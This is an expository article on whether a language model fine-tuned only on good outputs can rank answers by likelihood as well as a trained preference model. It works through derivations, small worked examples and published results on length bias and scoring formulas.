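# Imitation learning as an implicit preference model: ranking outputs by the likelihood a fine-tuned language model assigns

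## Training on good answers and training on comparisons

In imitation learning, engineers train a language model further on examples of good outputs, so that it becomes more likely to produce text like them. Although this training involves no comparisons, the model can also rank two answers to the same question: one computes the probability it assigns to each and takes the more probable answer to be the better one. The more usual tool for ranking is a preference model, which engineers train on pairs of outputs with the better one labelled. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared the two methods on nine datasets in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), and found that which method ranks better depends heavily on the kind of task.

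### The probability of a whole output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train language models after the initial stage, sets out. For a prompt x and an output y of n tokens:

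P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose an output has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each conditioned on the tokens before it. The probability of the output is the product of these, 0.36. Real outputs run to dozens or hundreds of tokens, so the product can become very small. A hundred tokens at 0.8 each give about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In practice people therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For the three-token output, the sum is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the output.

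A language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it would almost never write itself. It can therefore rank answers written by people or other models, as well as its own samples, by computing the probability of each answer token by token.

### Fine-tuning on examples

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the objective as maximizing the sum of token log-probabilities over the training text. The resulting model continues a prompt the way similar text in its training corpus continues. If given Lambert's example prompt, "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are a common kind of text.

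The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, keeps the next-token objective and mostly changes the data. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue training on those. They usually leave the prompt tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to predict answers and not questions, and they use a much lower learning rate. For the open model OLMo 2, Lambert gives a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning. The datasets are small compared with those used in pretraining. Soon after the release of ChatGPT, sets of about 10,000 human-written examples were the state of the art, and Lambert now says that an excellent starting point takes around a million prompts. After this stage, a model asked for the capital of France replies that it is Paris.

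Training on good answers raises the probability of each token in an example answer, given the tokens before it. The data contain no bad answers and no ranking of the good ones.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt, one labelled better (the "chosen" output) and the other worse (the "rejected" output).

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 such comparisons at OpenAI for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using posts from Reddit. In one post, a twenty-year-old man says he is nervous about his first ever date tomorrow, when they will cycle to the beach, and asks for tips. One summary describes a first date after three years in a relationship, says the writer is terrified, and asks what to bring. Another describes a first ever date, mentions the cycling and the beach, and asks for tips on what to do and bring. The post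 has no single right summary, but a labeller who reads both and picks the second has made a preference pair.

Lambert stresses that "chosen" means only better than the other output in the pair. Both may be wrong, or both right, and a model can still learn from the label. He says comparisons are collected mainly because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The labels don't have to come from people hired to provide them. Jiang and colleagues describe datasets that infer readers' preferences from votes on question-and-answer websites, and others in which a second language model judges the answers.

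### What a ranker is for

Developers want a model that can score outputs, because sampling from a language model takes little compute and the samples vary in quality. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists several current uses for such models, three of which matter most here.

The simplest use is filtering, in which a developer generates many outputs, scores them all, and keeps only the best as training data. When the developer then fine-tunes the same model on those outputs, the procedure is called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt.

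A system can also use a ranker when it answers a question, with no further training. In best-of-N sampling, the system generates N answers and returns the one the ranker scores highest. Lambert notes that the premium tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques that use extra computation on a single query.

The most demanding use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes outputs, the ranker scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This repeats many times, and any systematic error in the scores affects the model's behaviour. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Since late 2024, developers have increasingly used automatic checks as the reward for problems whose answers a program can verify, such as much of mathematics and coding. The learned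 ranker is then used where no such check exists, for instance to judge whether a summary is good or a reply is helpful.

### Two candidates for the job

A language model fine-tuned only on good outputs can also be used to rank outputs. Each output is scored by summing or averaging the log-probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, and higher scores rank first. The idea is that fine-tuning has moved probability towards text that resembles the good examples, so better outputs should generally be more probable. Jiang and colleagues count supervised fine-tuning on preferred outputs among the four main ways of using preference data, and a developer who has already done it can rank outputs without training a second model.

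The scalar preference model is a separate model trained to score texts. It also starts as a language model, but its developers add a small output layer, or head, that returns one number for a whole text. They then train it on preference pairs to give the better text in each pair the higher number. Much of the literature calls it a reward model, after its use in RLHF. Training requires pairs, so somebody has to produce and label the worse outputs.

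### Ranked tasks, binary tasks and pairwise accuracy

Askell and colleagues compared these candidates on two types of task. In a ranked task, outputs fall on a scale of quality with many levels. Summarization is the standard example. In a binary task, an output is either right or wrong, as when a Python function passes or fails its tests.

Askell and colleagues note that the line between binary and ranked tasks is not always sharp. Whether code passes its tests is binary, but the quality of code seems more like a continuum, so the same code can fall on either side depending on what is being judged. Binary tasks can also be written as preference pairs by matching a correct output with an incorrect one, as Askell and colleagues did throughout. The training procedure then handles pairs from both kinds of task identically. The difference appears only across the full set of pairs, where a middling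 summary may be chosen in one pair and rejected in another, whereas a function that passes its tests is never rejected.

The natural measure for both types is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better output gets the higher score. *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test of reward models, uses it on pairs of chosen and rejected outputs. Guessing gives 50%, so a ranker at 60% has covered a fifth of the distance from chance to a perfect score. Guessing scores lower on some newer tests. Malik and colleagues compare one good output with three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%, and the resulting percentages are not comparable with those from pairwise tests.

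No ranker can match human labels perfectly, because people disagree about which output is better. In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with the researchers on about 77% of a set of comparisons, and that the researchers agreed with one another on about 73%. A ranker that scored around 75% on such pairs would agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Pairwise accuracy also counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, and it does not fully predict how useful a ranker will be. Malik and colleagues found that the reward model with the top benchmark score can be a poor choice for RLHF if it comes from a different model family than the model being trained.

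### Where the question came from

The summarisation project had made training on comparisons look very effective. Stiennon and colleagues trained some models only to imitate human-written summaries, and trained others further by RLHF, with a reward model built from the comparisons. Human judges preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times as large. Part of the gap is due to length, because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explains about a third of the gap.

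They attributed the problem to a mismatch between the imitation objective and quality. The objective does not distinguish grave errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as a different synonym. It also pushes the model to give probability to every human example in the data, including the poor ones. Both criticisms apply directly to using the imitation model as a ranker, since its scores are computed from those probabilities.

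Still, the experiment tested how well models write summaries, not how well they rank them, and it covered only one kind of task. A 2021 result had already suggested similar gains on right-or-wrong tasks, because a model trained to tell correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from incorrect ones made better use of additional data than imitation did. Askell and colleagues asked more generally, "when and by how much do discriminators and preference models outperform imitation learning?" ("Discriminator" is their word for a preference model trained on a binary task.) Their reason was practical. They argued that if a model can hardly learn to recognise good outputs, reinforcement learning will hardly teach it to produce them, so the ranker's accuracy gives an early indication of what RLHF can achieve.

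The preference model did much better than the imitation model on ranked tasks, and its lead often grew with model size. On binary tasks, the two performed about equally well at every size.

### Three differences at once

Askell and colleagues found the direction of this result intuitive, because imitation learning on a ranked dataset means either training on only the very best outputs, which leaves little data, or imitating many mediocre ones. This explanation is plausible, but it covers only the data, and the two methods differ in other ways too.

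The scalar preference model trains on both outputs in each preference pair, whereas the imitation model trains only on the chosen one, so its training data contains no evidence of what a worse answer looks like.

The two kinds of training also use different losses. Next-token training raises the probability of one output, token by token, without comparing it to any other output. The preference model's loss depends on the difference between the scores of two whole outputs, and training raises the better output's score relative to the other's.

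Finally, the two models differ in how they score outputs. The imitation model's score comes from the same token probabilities it uses to generate text, while the preference model has a head used only for scoring.

An experiment that changes the training data, the loss and the read-out together cannot show which of them produced the lead on ranked tasks. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method from 2023, can help separate them. It uses both outputs of each pair and a loss that compares them, but still computes the score from token probabilities, with no added head. If a model trained by DPO ranks about as well as a scalar preference model trained on the same pairs, the read-out explains little of the lead, which must then come mostly from the use of rejected outputs or from the loss. If it ranks clearly worse, scoring by token probabilities is part of the problem.

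## What training on preferred outputs does to a model's probabilities

Training with the next-token loss moves the imitation model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training data, which contains only chosen outputs. How well those probabilities rank new outputs depends on how common good and bad outputs are among the chosen ones, and these frequencies differ between ranked and binary tasks.

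### The lowest possible loss

For one training example, the loss equals −ln q(y), where q(y) is the probability the model gives to the whole output y. (The prompt stays the same throughout, so the notation leaves it out.) If the chosen outputs for that prompt follow a distribution p, the average loss is

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the model's distribution q is from the data distribution p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each output the same probability it has among the chosen outputs.

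Suppose 70% of the chosen outputs for some prompt are answer A and 30% are answer B. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 increase the loss to 0.76, and equal probabilities increase it to 0.69. These losses are the same whether A or B is the better answer. The likelihood score of a fully trained imitation model therefore measures how common an output is among the chosen outputs, and it measures quality only to the extent that better outputs are more common among them.

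### Chosen outputs in a ranked task

We can work out how common a good output becomes in an idealised case with unlimited data, a model that can match any distribution, and preference pairs whose two members are drawn independently from the same pool. The base frequency μ(y) is how often an output y occurs in the pool, and the win rate w(y) is the probability that a labeller prefers y to another output picked at random from the pool.

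An output y can become the chosen member of a pair in two ways. It can be the first draw and beat the second, which has probability μ(y)w(y), or it can be the second draw and beat the first, which has the same probability. The chosen outputs therefore follow

p(y) = 2μ(y)w(y)

These probabilities sum to one, because the average win rate of a pool against itself is one half. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give the same result in proportional form, as the distribution that fine-tuning on preferred samples aims at. Taking logarithms separates the two influences:

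ln p(y) = ln μ(y) + ln w(y) + ln 2

A win rate cannot exceed 1, so an output that beats everything else in the pool can at most double its probability relative to its base frequency. This raises its log-likelihood by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). Poor outputs can lose more than good ones gain, since ln w(y) falls without limit as the win rate w(y) approaches zero. The loss is still modest for most outputs. A win rate of 0.1 lowers the log-likelihood by 1.6 nats, and one of 0.01 by 3.9.

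Base frequency varies far more than the effect of quality, so a difference in wording that no labeller would care about can easily outweigh that whole effect. For example, if two outputs are each 100 tokens long, and one has a probability of 0.8 at every token while the other has 0.6, their log-probabilities differ by 28.8 nats. Averaging over tokens does not help here, because it divides both scores by 100.

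Disagreement between labellers narrows that effect further. In the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, people agreed on roughly three quarters of comparisons. If a labeller picks the better output 75% of the time in every pair, win rates range only from 0.25 to 0.75. Quality then contributes at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats, to the difference in log-probability between the best and worst outputs in the pool.

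Not every ranked dataset fits the assumption about the pool. Askell and colleagues count HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, as a ranked task, but they built its pairs by matching the most sensible ending with another chosen at random. No ending is preferred in one pair and rejected in another, so the chosen outputs look more like those of a binary task.

### An example with three outputs

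For example, a prompt might have only three possible outputs, a, b and c, which make up 60%, 20% and 20% of the pool. Output b is truly the best, followed by a and then c, and the labeller always picks the better output. Comparing an output with itself counts as half a win. Output b beats a and c and ties with itself, so its win rate is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.5 for a and 0.1 for c.

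| Output | Place in true order | Base frequency μ | Win rate w | Frequency among chosen outputs, 2μw | Chosen frequency divided by μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| b | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| c | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

A perfectly trained imitation model reproduces the chosen frequencies, so its likelihood score ranks a first. Although b's win rate is 1.8 times a's, a is three times as frequent in the base pool. Among pairs of two different outputs, 43% match a with b, 43% match a with c, and 14% match b with c. The likelihood score misranks only the pairs of a and b, so its pairwise accuracy is 57%. A model that had learned only the pool's frequencies would score 50%, counting its tie between b and c as half right, so fine-tuning on the chosen outputs improves accuracy by seven percentage points.

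Dividing each chosen frequency by the base frequency gives 1.0, 1.8 and 0.2. These ratios restore the true order because each is twice the win rate. In practice, a developer has to estimate the base frequency with a reference model, and the result depends on which model they use.

The example is unfavourable to the likelihood score because its most common output is mediocre. If b made up 60% of the pool and a and c 20% each, the chosen frequencies would be 0.84 for b, 0.12 for a and 0.04 for c, and the likelihood score would order all three correctly. Likelihood can therefore rank outputs well, but the derivation shows that its ranking depends mostly on whether good outputs were already common in the pool, and only slightly on the labellers' choices.

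The same training improves the outputs the model writes more than it improves the model's ranking of outputs. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a sample from the ideal fine-tuned model beats a sample from the original pool with probability 0.5 + 2 Var(w), where Var(w) is the variance of the win rate across the pool. In the example (with b back at 20%), the variance is 0.064, so the fine-tuned model wins 62.8% of the time, although it still ranks a above b. In a very large pool without repeated outputs, and with a labeller who never makes mistakes, the variance is 1/12 and the win probability is 66.7%.

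They also compared the theory with experiments on Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. A judge model relabelled the preference pairs in a dialogue dataset and measured win rates after training. The win rate from fine-tuning on preferred samples was close to its theoretical value, while the win rate from RLHF was well below its theoretical value. This gives some support for p(y) = 2μ(y)w(y) as a description of real fine-tuning, since the win-rate formula follows from it. But the win rate reflects the average quality of samples, which can improve while individual outputs stay in the wrong order.

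The ceiling of ln 2 comes from choosing between two outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people pick one of K candidates, as users of image generators often do, and a developer trains the next model on the picks. Under the paper's model of how people choose, this training multiplies the base frequency of each output by a factor between 0 and K. For K = 2 the factor is 2w(y). For the four images that Midjourney offers per prompt, the ceiling is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and for a hundred candidates it is only 4.6.

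In the small example, picking the best of four draws is enough for the likelihood score to recover the true order, because b then makes up 59% of the chosen outputs, a 41% and c 0.2%. The developer can get the same effect with a second round of pairs, by sampling them from the fine-tuned model, having them labelled, and training on the winners. Ferbach and colleagues prove that further rounds eventually concentrate all the probability on the highest-reward outputs, if the first model gave them some probability. However, picking the best of four discards three quarters of the outputs instead of half. Askell and colleagues described this dilemma between training on little data and imitating mediocre work.

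### Keeping only correct outputs

In a binary task the developer can throw away every wrong output before training. Let μ(C) be the total base frequency of the correct outputs. The outputs that remain follow

p(y) = μ(y) / μ(C) if y is correct, and p(y) = 0 if y is wrong

This derivation is idealised in the same way as the one for ranked tasks. A model that reaches the minimum loss gives every wrong output a probability of zero, so every correct output outranks every wrong one, however rare the correct one is. If a and b are correct and c is wrong, base frequencies of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 become probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

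The filter also works when the most common output is wrong. If a is wrong and b and c are correct, the frequencies become 0 for a and 0.5 each for b and c, so training ranks b and c above a even though a's base frequency was three times that of either. Correct outputs are still ordered by base frequency, but this does not affect pairwise accuracy on a binary task.

A mediocre summary enters the training data whenever it is paired with a worse one. A function that fails its tests never does, provided that the filter also removes pairs in which both functions fail. If a developer kept those pairs and chose an output from each by coin flip, wrong outputs would return to the training data, and c would again make up 4% of it.

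Real models fall short of this ideal, partly because a language model's output function gives every token a probability above zero, so a wrong output never becomes impossible. The more important reason is that the training set contains only a handful of correct outputs for most prompts, and often just one. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) points out that, with a single preferred answer, the loss approaches zero only if the probability of that answer approaches one. The probability of every other output must then approach zero, including correct solutions missing from the data. On the training prompts, minimizing the loss therefore separates outputs the model has seen from all others, whether or not those others are correct.

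On new prompts the model has to generalise from these examples, and its probabilities again reflect both correctness and style. Suppose a function is correct with "<=" in a loop condition and wrong with "<", and the model gives the two symbols probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. If the rest of the function gets the same probabilities either way, the correct version's log-likelihood is 0.69 nats higher. A third version, also correct but in an unusual style, could easily score 20 nats below both, so ranking by likelihood would put the buggy function above a working one.

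### Outputs the model never sees

The next-token loss is computed only on the tokens of chosen outputs. Raising the probability of one token lowers the combined probability of its alternatives at that position, because the probabilities sum to one. But a language model uses the same parameters for every text, so an update on one output also changes the probabilities of others, and those of similar outputs tend to rise or fall together.

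Rejected outputs usually resemble chosen ones. For example, the two summaries of the Reddit post about a first date share a subject and a style. Training on the better summary makes similar text more probable and text that is not a summary less probable. The worse summary can therefore become more probable too.

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a language model with 350 million parameters, on only the chosen responses from a set of Anthropic's dialogues with preference labels. They tracked the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses during training. The two rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more probable than the chosen ones. They attribute this to the loss having no term that penalises rejected responses. Their proposed method adds a small penalty based on the ratio between the odds of the two responses.

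The same thing happens on a binary task with a much larger model. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the known one, and paired correct solutions with wrong ones. When they fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions alone, the log-probabilities of the wrong ones also rose and stayed only slightly lower than those of the correct ones. In the ideal binary case, they would have fallen sharply. The grading may have contributed, because it checked only the final number, and a wrong solution can share most of its steps with a correct one.

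They repeated the training with the dataset's human-written solutions. The gap between the model's own correct and wrong solutions was then slightly wider, but the probability of the correct ones barely rose.

A ranking can improve even when the probability of rejected outputs rises, as long as the probability of chosen outputs rises faster. This is because pairwise accuracy depends on the difference between the two scores. The worrying result in both experiments is the narrow gap between chosen and rejected outputs, but it is only indirect evidence about ranking, because average log-probabilities don't determine the share of pairs in the right order. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how individual training steps change a network's predictions, cautions that higher confidence in correct responses does not necessarily mean better alignment, generalisation or reasoning.

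Pang and colleagues also trained on both members of each pair, with a loss that combines DPO and the next-token loss. This raised the probability of the correct solutions and lowered that of the wrong ones. After one round the model solved 73.1% of the test problems, compared with 65.2% after fine-tuning on correct solutions alone and 61.8% after DPO without the next-token loss. Pang and colleagues suggest that the objective needs to include the rejected solutions. DPO alone also includes them, but it lowered the probability of the correct solutions during training, even as the gap between correct and wrong ones widened. Training on rejected outputs can evidently help a model separate good outputs from bad without making it better at producing good ones.

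### Fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

Writing fine-tuning as a form of reinforcement learning makes the lack of grading easier to see. In policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, the model samples an output y and a reward function gives it a score r(y). The update then follows r(y) ∇ ln π(y), where π(y) is the probability the model gives to y and ∇ ln π(y) is the direction in which the log-probability of y rises fastest.

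Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in this form. For a demonstration y*, meaning an example output from the training data, the usual update direction equals an average over outputs sampled from the model:

∇ ln π(y*) = E [ (1 / π(y)) × 1[y = y*] × ∇ ln π(y) ]

The term 1[y = y*] is 1 if the sampled output matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. The model would sample y* with probability π(y*), which cancels the division by π(y) and leaves the ordinary fine-tuning gradient.

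In this form, the reward is the matching term, which is 1 for the demonstration and 0 for every other output, regardless of quality. An excellent demonstration gets the same reward as one that was merely the better of two poor answers, and a good paraphrase of the demonstration gets the same reward as nonsense. An output can gain more total reward only by appearing more often in the data. In the three-output example, a is the demonstration in 60% of updates and b in 36%, with the same reward each time, so the model again learns how common they are.

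The factor 1/π(y) gives extra weight to demonstrations that have a low probability under the model. A demonstration with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 2, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000. Wu and colleagues argue that this weighting makes training unstable and prone to overfitting rare examples. They cancel the weighting by multiplying the loss on each token by the token's own probability. Across five mathematics benchmarks, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.9% to 18.0%, and their version raised it to 31.6%.

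This is a large gain in solving problems, but the reward is still 1 for every demonstration. The change may even make the likelihood score less useful for ranking. If we apply the reweighted loss to whole outputs, minimizing it puts all the probability on the most common chosen output instead of matching how often each output was chosen. In the three-output example, that is the mediocre output, *a*.

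Wu and colleagues present the connection to reinforcement learning as a theoretical lens. Ordinary fine-tuning involves no sampling, and rewriting its gradient in reinforcement learning terms doesn't change it, so the rewriting is not separate evidence that likelihood ranks outputs badly. It does clarify what fine-tuning lacks, and Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), who start from the same equation in *GFT*, identify the absence of "comparative feedback over alternatives" as one of fine-tuning's two weaknesses.

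The method supplies that feedback by assigning rewards to eight answers for each prompt: one expert demonstration, three from a larger model and four from the model being trained. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. The method also limits the weight on improbable tokens.

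On one mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 70.5% with this method and 60.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the larger model's answers to ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the result, at 60.4%, so the extra answers alone do not explain the gain. When Gan and colleagues removed the group comparison but kept the limit on weights, accuracy dropped most on olympiad problems, the hardest set in that test. These results show that comparisons between outputs improve how often the model solves a problem, but they don't measure how much the comparisons would improve its ranking of outputs by likelihood.

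## Turning token probabilities into a score for ranking

An imitation model gives a probability for each token, so ranking outputs requires combining these probabilities into one score per output. Developers use several formulas for this, and two formulas can put the same pair of outputs in opposite orders. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on only the correct endings in HellaSwag, a common-sense test that Askell and colleagues count as a ranked task. The ending with the highest summed log-probability was correct 61.65% of the time. Dividing each sum by the number of characters in the ending raised this to 80.15%, with no change to the model.

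### From text to log-probabilities

The developer first joins the prompt and the output into one sequence, preferably in the layout used for fine-tuning. Both outputs in a pair need exactly the same layout, because small differences can change the result. On Lambada, a test of completing passages, Askell and colleagues found that formatting changed accuracy far more than adding their long prompt of example conversations. Sood and Savelka cite a 2025 finding by Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense that accuracy on multiple-choice tests swung by up to 11% depending only on whether the space before the answer letter was part of the letter's token.

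The model then processes the whole sequence in a single forward pass, with no sampling because the output already exists. At each position, it predicts the next token from the actual text so far, even if it would have generated different text. This is called teacher forcing, and *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to a model's answers, uses it for all its probabilities. The prediction for each token comes from the position before it, so the log-probability of the output's first token comes from the last position of the prompt. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, *LUMOS* includes that reasoning in the sequence.

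Next, the developer discards the log-probabilities of the prompt tokens. If the score is a sum, this doesn't change the ranking, because both outputs follow the same prompt and it adds the same amount to each. In Sood and Savelka's results for models trained only on correct answers, including the context changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on all five benchmarks and at all four model sizes. If the score is a mean, the prompt tokens must be excluded, because otherwise a long output after a prompt full of improbable words would get a better average just for being long.

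Masking the prompt also helps during training. Askell and colleagues found that computing the loss only on response tokens significantly improved their imitation models, and they used this mask for all their imitation results.

The developer also has to decide whether to count the token that ends a response. If it isn't counted, "Paris" can never score lower than "Paris, on the Seine", because the longer output's sum contains the same term for "Paris" plus several more that cannot be positive. The longer output can score higher if the end token is counted, because each score then includes the probability that the answer stops where it does.

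### The formulas

The simplest score for an output y of n tokens, given a prompt x, is the sum of its token log-probabilities, which equals the log-probability of the whole output:

S_sum(y) = ln P(y | x) = Σ ln P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Dividing by the number of tokens gives the mean:

S_mean(y) = S_sum(y) / n

A developer can also subtract the log-probability that a reference model gives to the same output after the same prompt:

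S_ref(y) = ln P(y | x) − ln P_ref(y | x)

The last variant uses one model twice, with and without the prompt. It measures how much the prompt raises the output's probability, and is called (pointwise) mutual information:

S_MI(y) = ln P(y | x) − ln P(y)

In each case the output with the higher score ranks first.

Askell and colleagues used the sum of the token log-probabilities in training, as is usual, and the mean to compare outputs. They report that averaging significantly improved the imitation models' accuracy when responses had different lengths. This practical improvement is the case for the mean. The derivation in the previous section gives no particular reason to rank by it, because that derivation concerns the probability of whole outputs, which the sum measures.

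They used mutual information for a different test, which consisted of about 200 hand-written comparisons of more and less helpful, honest or harmless replies. The replies varied greatly in length, and the choice of formula significantly affected the results. They also compared the sum, the mean and mutual information on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed so that larger models would do worse. The official score for the multiple-choice version they used is the sum. Accuracy changed similarly with model size under all three formulas, but its level depended greatly on the formula. The models had not been fine-tuned on good answers to such questions, so this comparison is evidence about the formulas, not about imitation learning.

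### A worked example

Suppose output A has 5 tokens with a log-probability of −0.6 each, and output B has 20 tokens at −0.4 each. A ranks higher by summed log-probability (−3.0 versus −8.0), but B ranks higher by mean log-probability (−0.4 versus −0.6).

If we add ten highly predictable filler tokens to A, such as a stock closing phrase, each with a log probability of −0.05, A's sum falls slightly, to −3.5, but its mean rises to −0.23. A now beats B on the mean, although its content is no better.

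A reference model gives A a sum of −2.5 without the filler, and gives B a sum of −12. If it also finds the filler as predictable as the fine-tuned model does, the scores are:

| Output | Tokens | Sum | Mean | Reference model's sum | Difference from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −3.0 | −0.60 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| A with filler | 15 | −3.5 | −0.23 | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 20 | −8.0 | −0.40 | −12.0 | +4.0 |

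The difference ranks B above A, and the filler cancels out. Fine-tuning made B about 55 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and A only 0.6 times as likely.

The mutual information score is an output's summed log-probability with the prompt minus its sum without the prompt. Suppose the sum without the prompt is −4 for A, a generic answer, and −40 for B, which mentions many details from the prompt. The scores are then +1 for A and +32 for B. B's large score means that it fits this prompt much better than it fits prompts in general. B could still be incorrect, since a summary can repeat every name in a post and get the story wrong.

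### Length

Log-probabilities are never positive, so each additional token lowers their sum or leaves it unchanged. Early evidence that this hurts ranking came from Codex, OpenAI's model for writing Python. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) sampled several solutions to each programming problem and picked one by its log-probability. Picking by the mean per token solved more problems than picking at random, while picking by the sum could do slightly worse than random. They also fine-tuned a version of Codex on correct functions only, which makes it an imitation model in the sense used here. With this version, picking by the mean beat random choice by 11.6 percentage points on average, over two points more than with the original Codex.

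Sood and Savelka give a more recent comparison, on five multiple-choice tests. These are the accuracies of their 8-billion-parameter model after training on correct answers alone:

| Test | Options | Sum | Mean per token | Mean per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (endings of a scene) | 4 | 61.65% | 78.08% | 80.15% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 64.64% | 68.50% | 68.84% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 2 | 81.45% | 82.32% | 82.05% |
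| SciQ (science questions) | 4 | 94.50% | 94.70% | 95.80% |
| WinoGrande (filling a blank) | 2 | 72.78% | 72.21% | not used |

On HellaSwag, the scoring formula can matter more than model size. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored by the mean reached 64.71%, more than the 8-billion-parameter model scored by the sum. On WinoGrande, the formula hardly matters, probably because the two candidate sentences differ only in the word or name that fills the blank, so they are nearly the same length. PIQA's paired solutions are also similarly worded.

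Given these figures, the scalar preference model in Askell and colleagues' paper would have looked much stronger on HellaSwag if they had scored the imitation model by sums. They used means, so their result does not depend on handicapping the imitation model in this way.

Some researchers compromise between the sum and the mean by dividing the sum by n^α. An α of 0 gives the sum and an α of 1 gives the mean. In the worked example (without filler), the preference switches from A to B at an α of about 0.71. There is no general reason to pick a particular value, so a developer has to tune α on labelled comparisons, which an imitation model was supposed to make unnecessary.

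A correction can also fail to improve accuracy on average. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports tests of both mutual information and division by n^α on models that take images as well as text. Both corrections raised accuracy on questions where the correct option was shorter and lowered it where the correct option was longer. Average gains were small or negative. The result for division by length is surprising, because dividing a negative sum by a larger number normally helps the longer option. It suggests that one has to measure the direction of the bias for each model and task before correcting for it.

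Subtracting a reference log-probability only partly removes the effect of length, because the difference is still a sum over tokens. If fine-tuning raises the log-probability of every token in the expected style by 0.05 nats, a 200-token output gains 10 nats and a 20-token output gains only 1, even if the two are equally good.

### Predictable tokens

The mean gives every token equal weight, however informative it is, so the filler in the worked example raises the score. The same problem occurs in real text even when nobody adds filler on purpose.

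In *LBR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found length bias in recommendation systems that use a language model to generate the title of the next product a customer may want. Summed log-probabilities strongly favoured products with short titles. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens shifted the bias to long titles and could make recommendations less accurate. This shift happens because the system only allows titles from a catalogue. After the first few words, often only one or two continuations are possible, so the later tokens get probabilities close to 1. Long titles contain more of these tokens, which raise their mean log-probability.

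Their remedy measures a token's length as the base-2 logarithm of the number of valid options at that step. A token with only one valid option has zero length, one with two options has length 1, and one with eight has length 3. Combined with a separate correction to how the model weighs long titles in a customer's history, this improved a standard measure of recommendation quality by 16.82% on average. Free text has no catalogue that limits the next word, so the remedy does not apply directly to summaries or dialogue.

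In written reasoning, ranking by mean log-probability can favor solutions with longer steps. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) had four models write 20 solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems, then used another model's mean log-probability to pick five solutions per problem as training data. The selected solutions had consistently longer reasoning steps than the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the first token of each step, which is hard to predict because the reasoning can branch there. A longer step has more easy tokens after the first, so the first token lowers the mean less.

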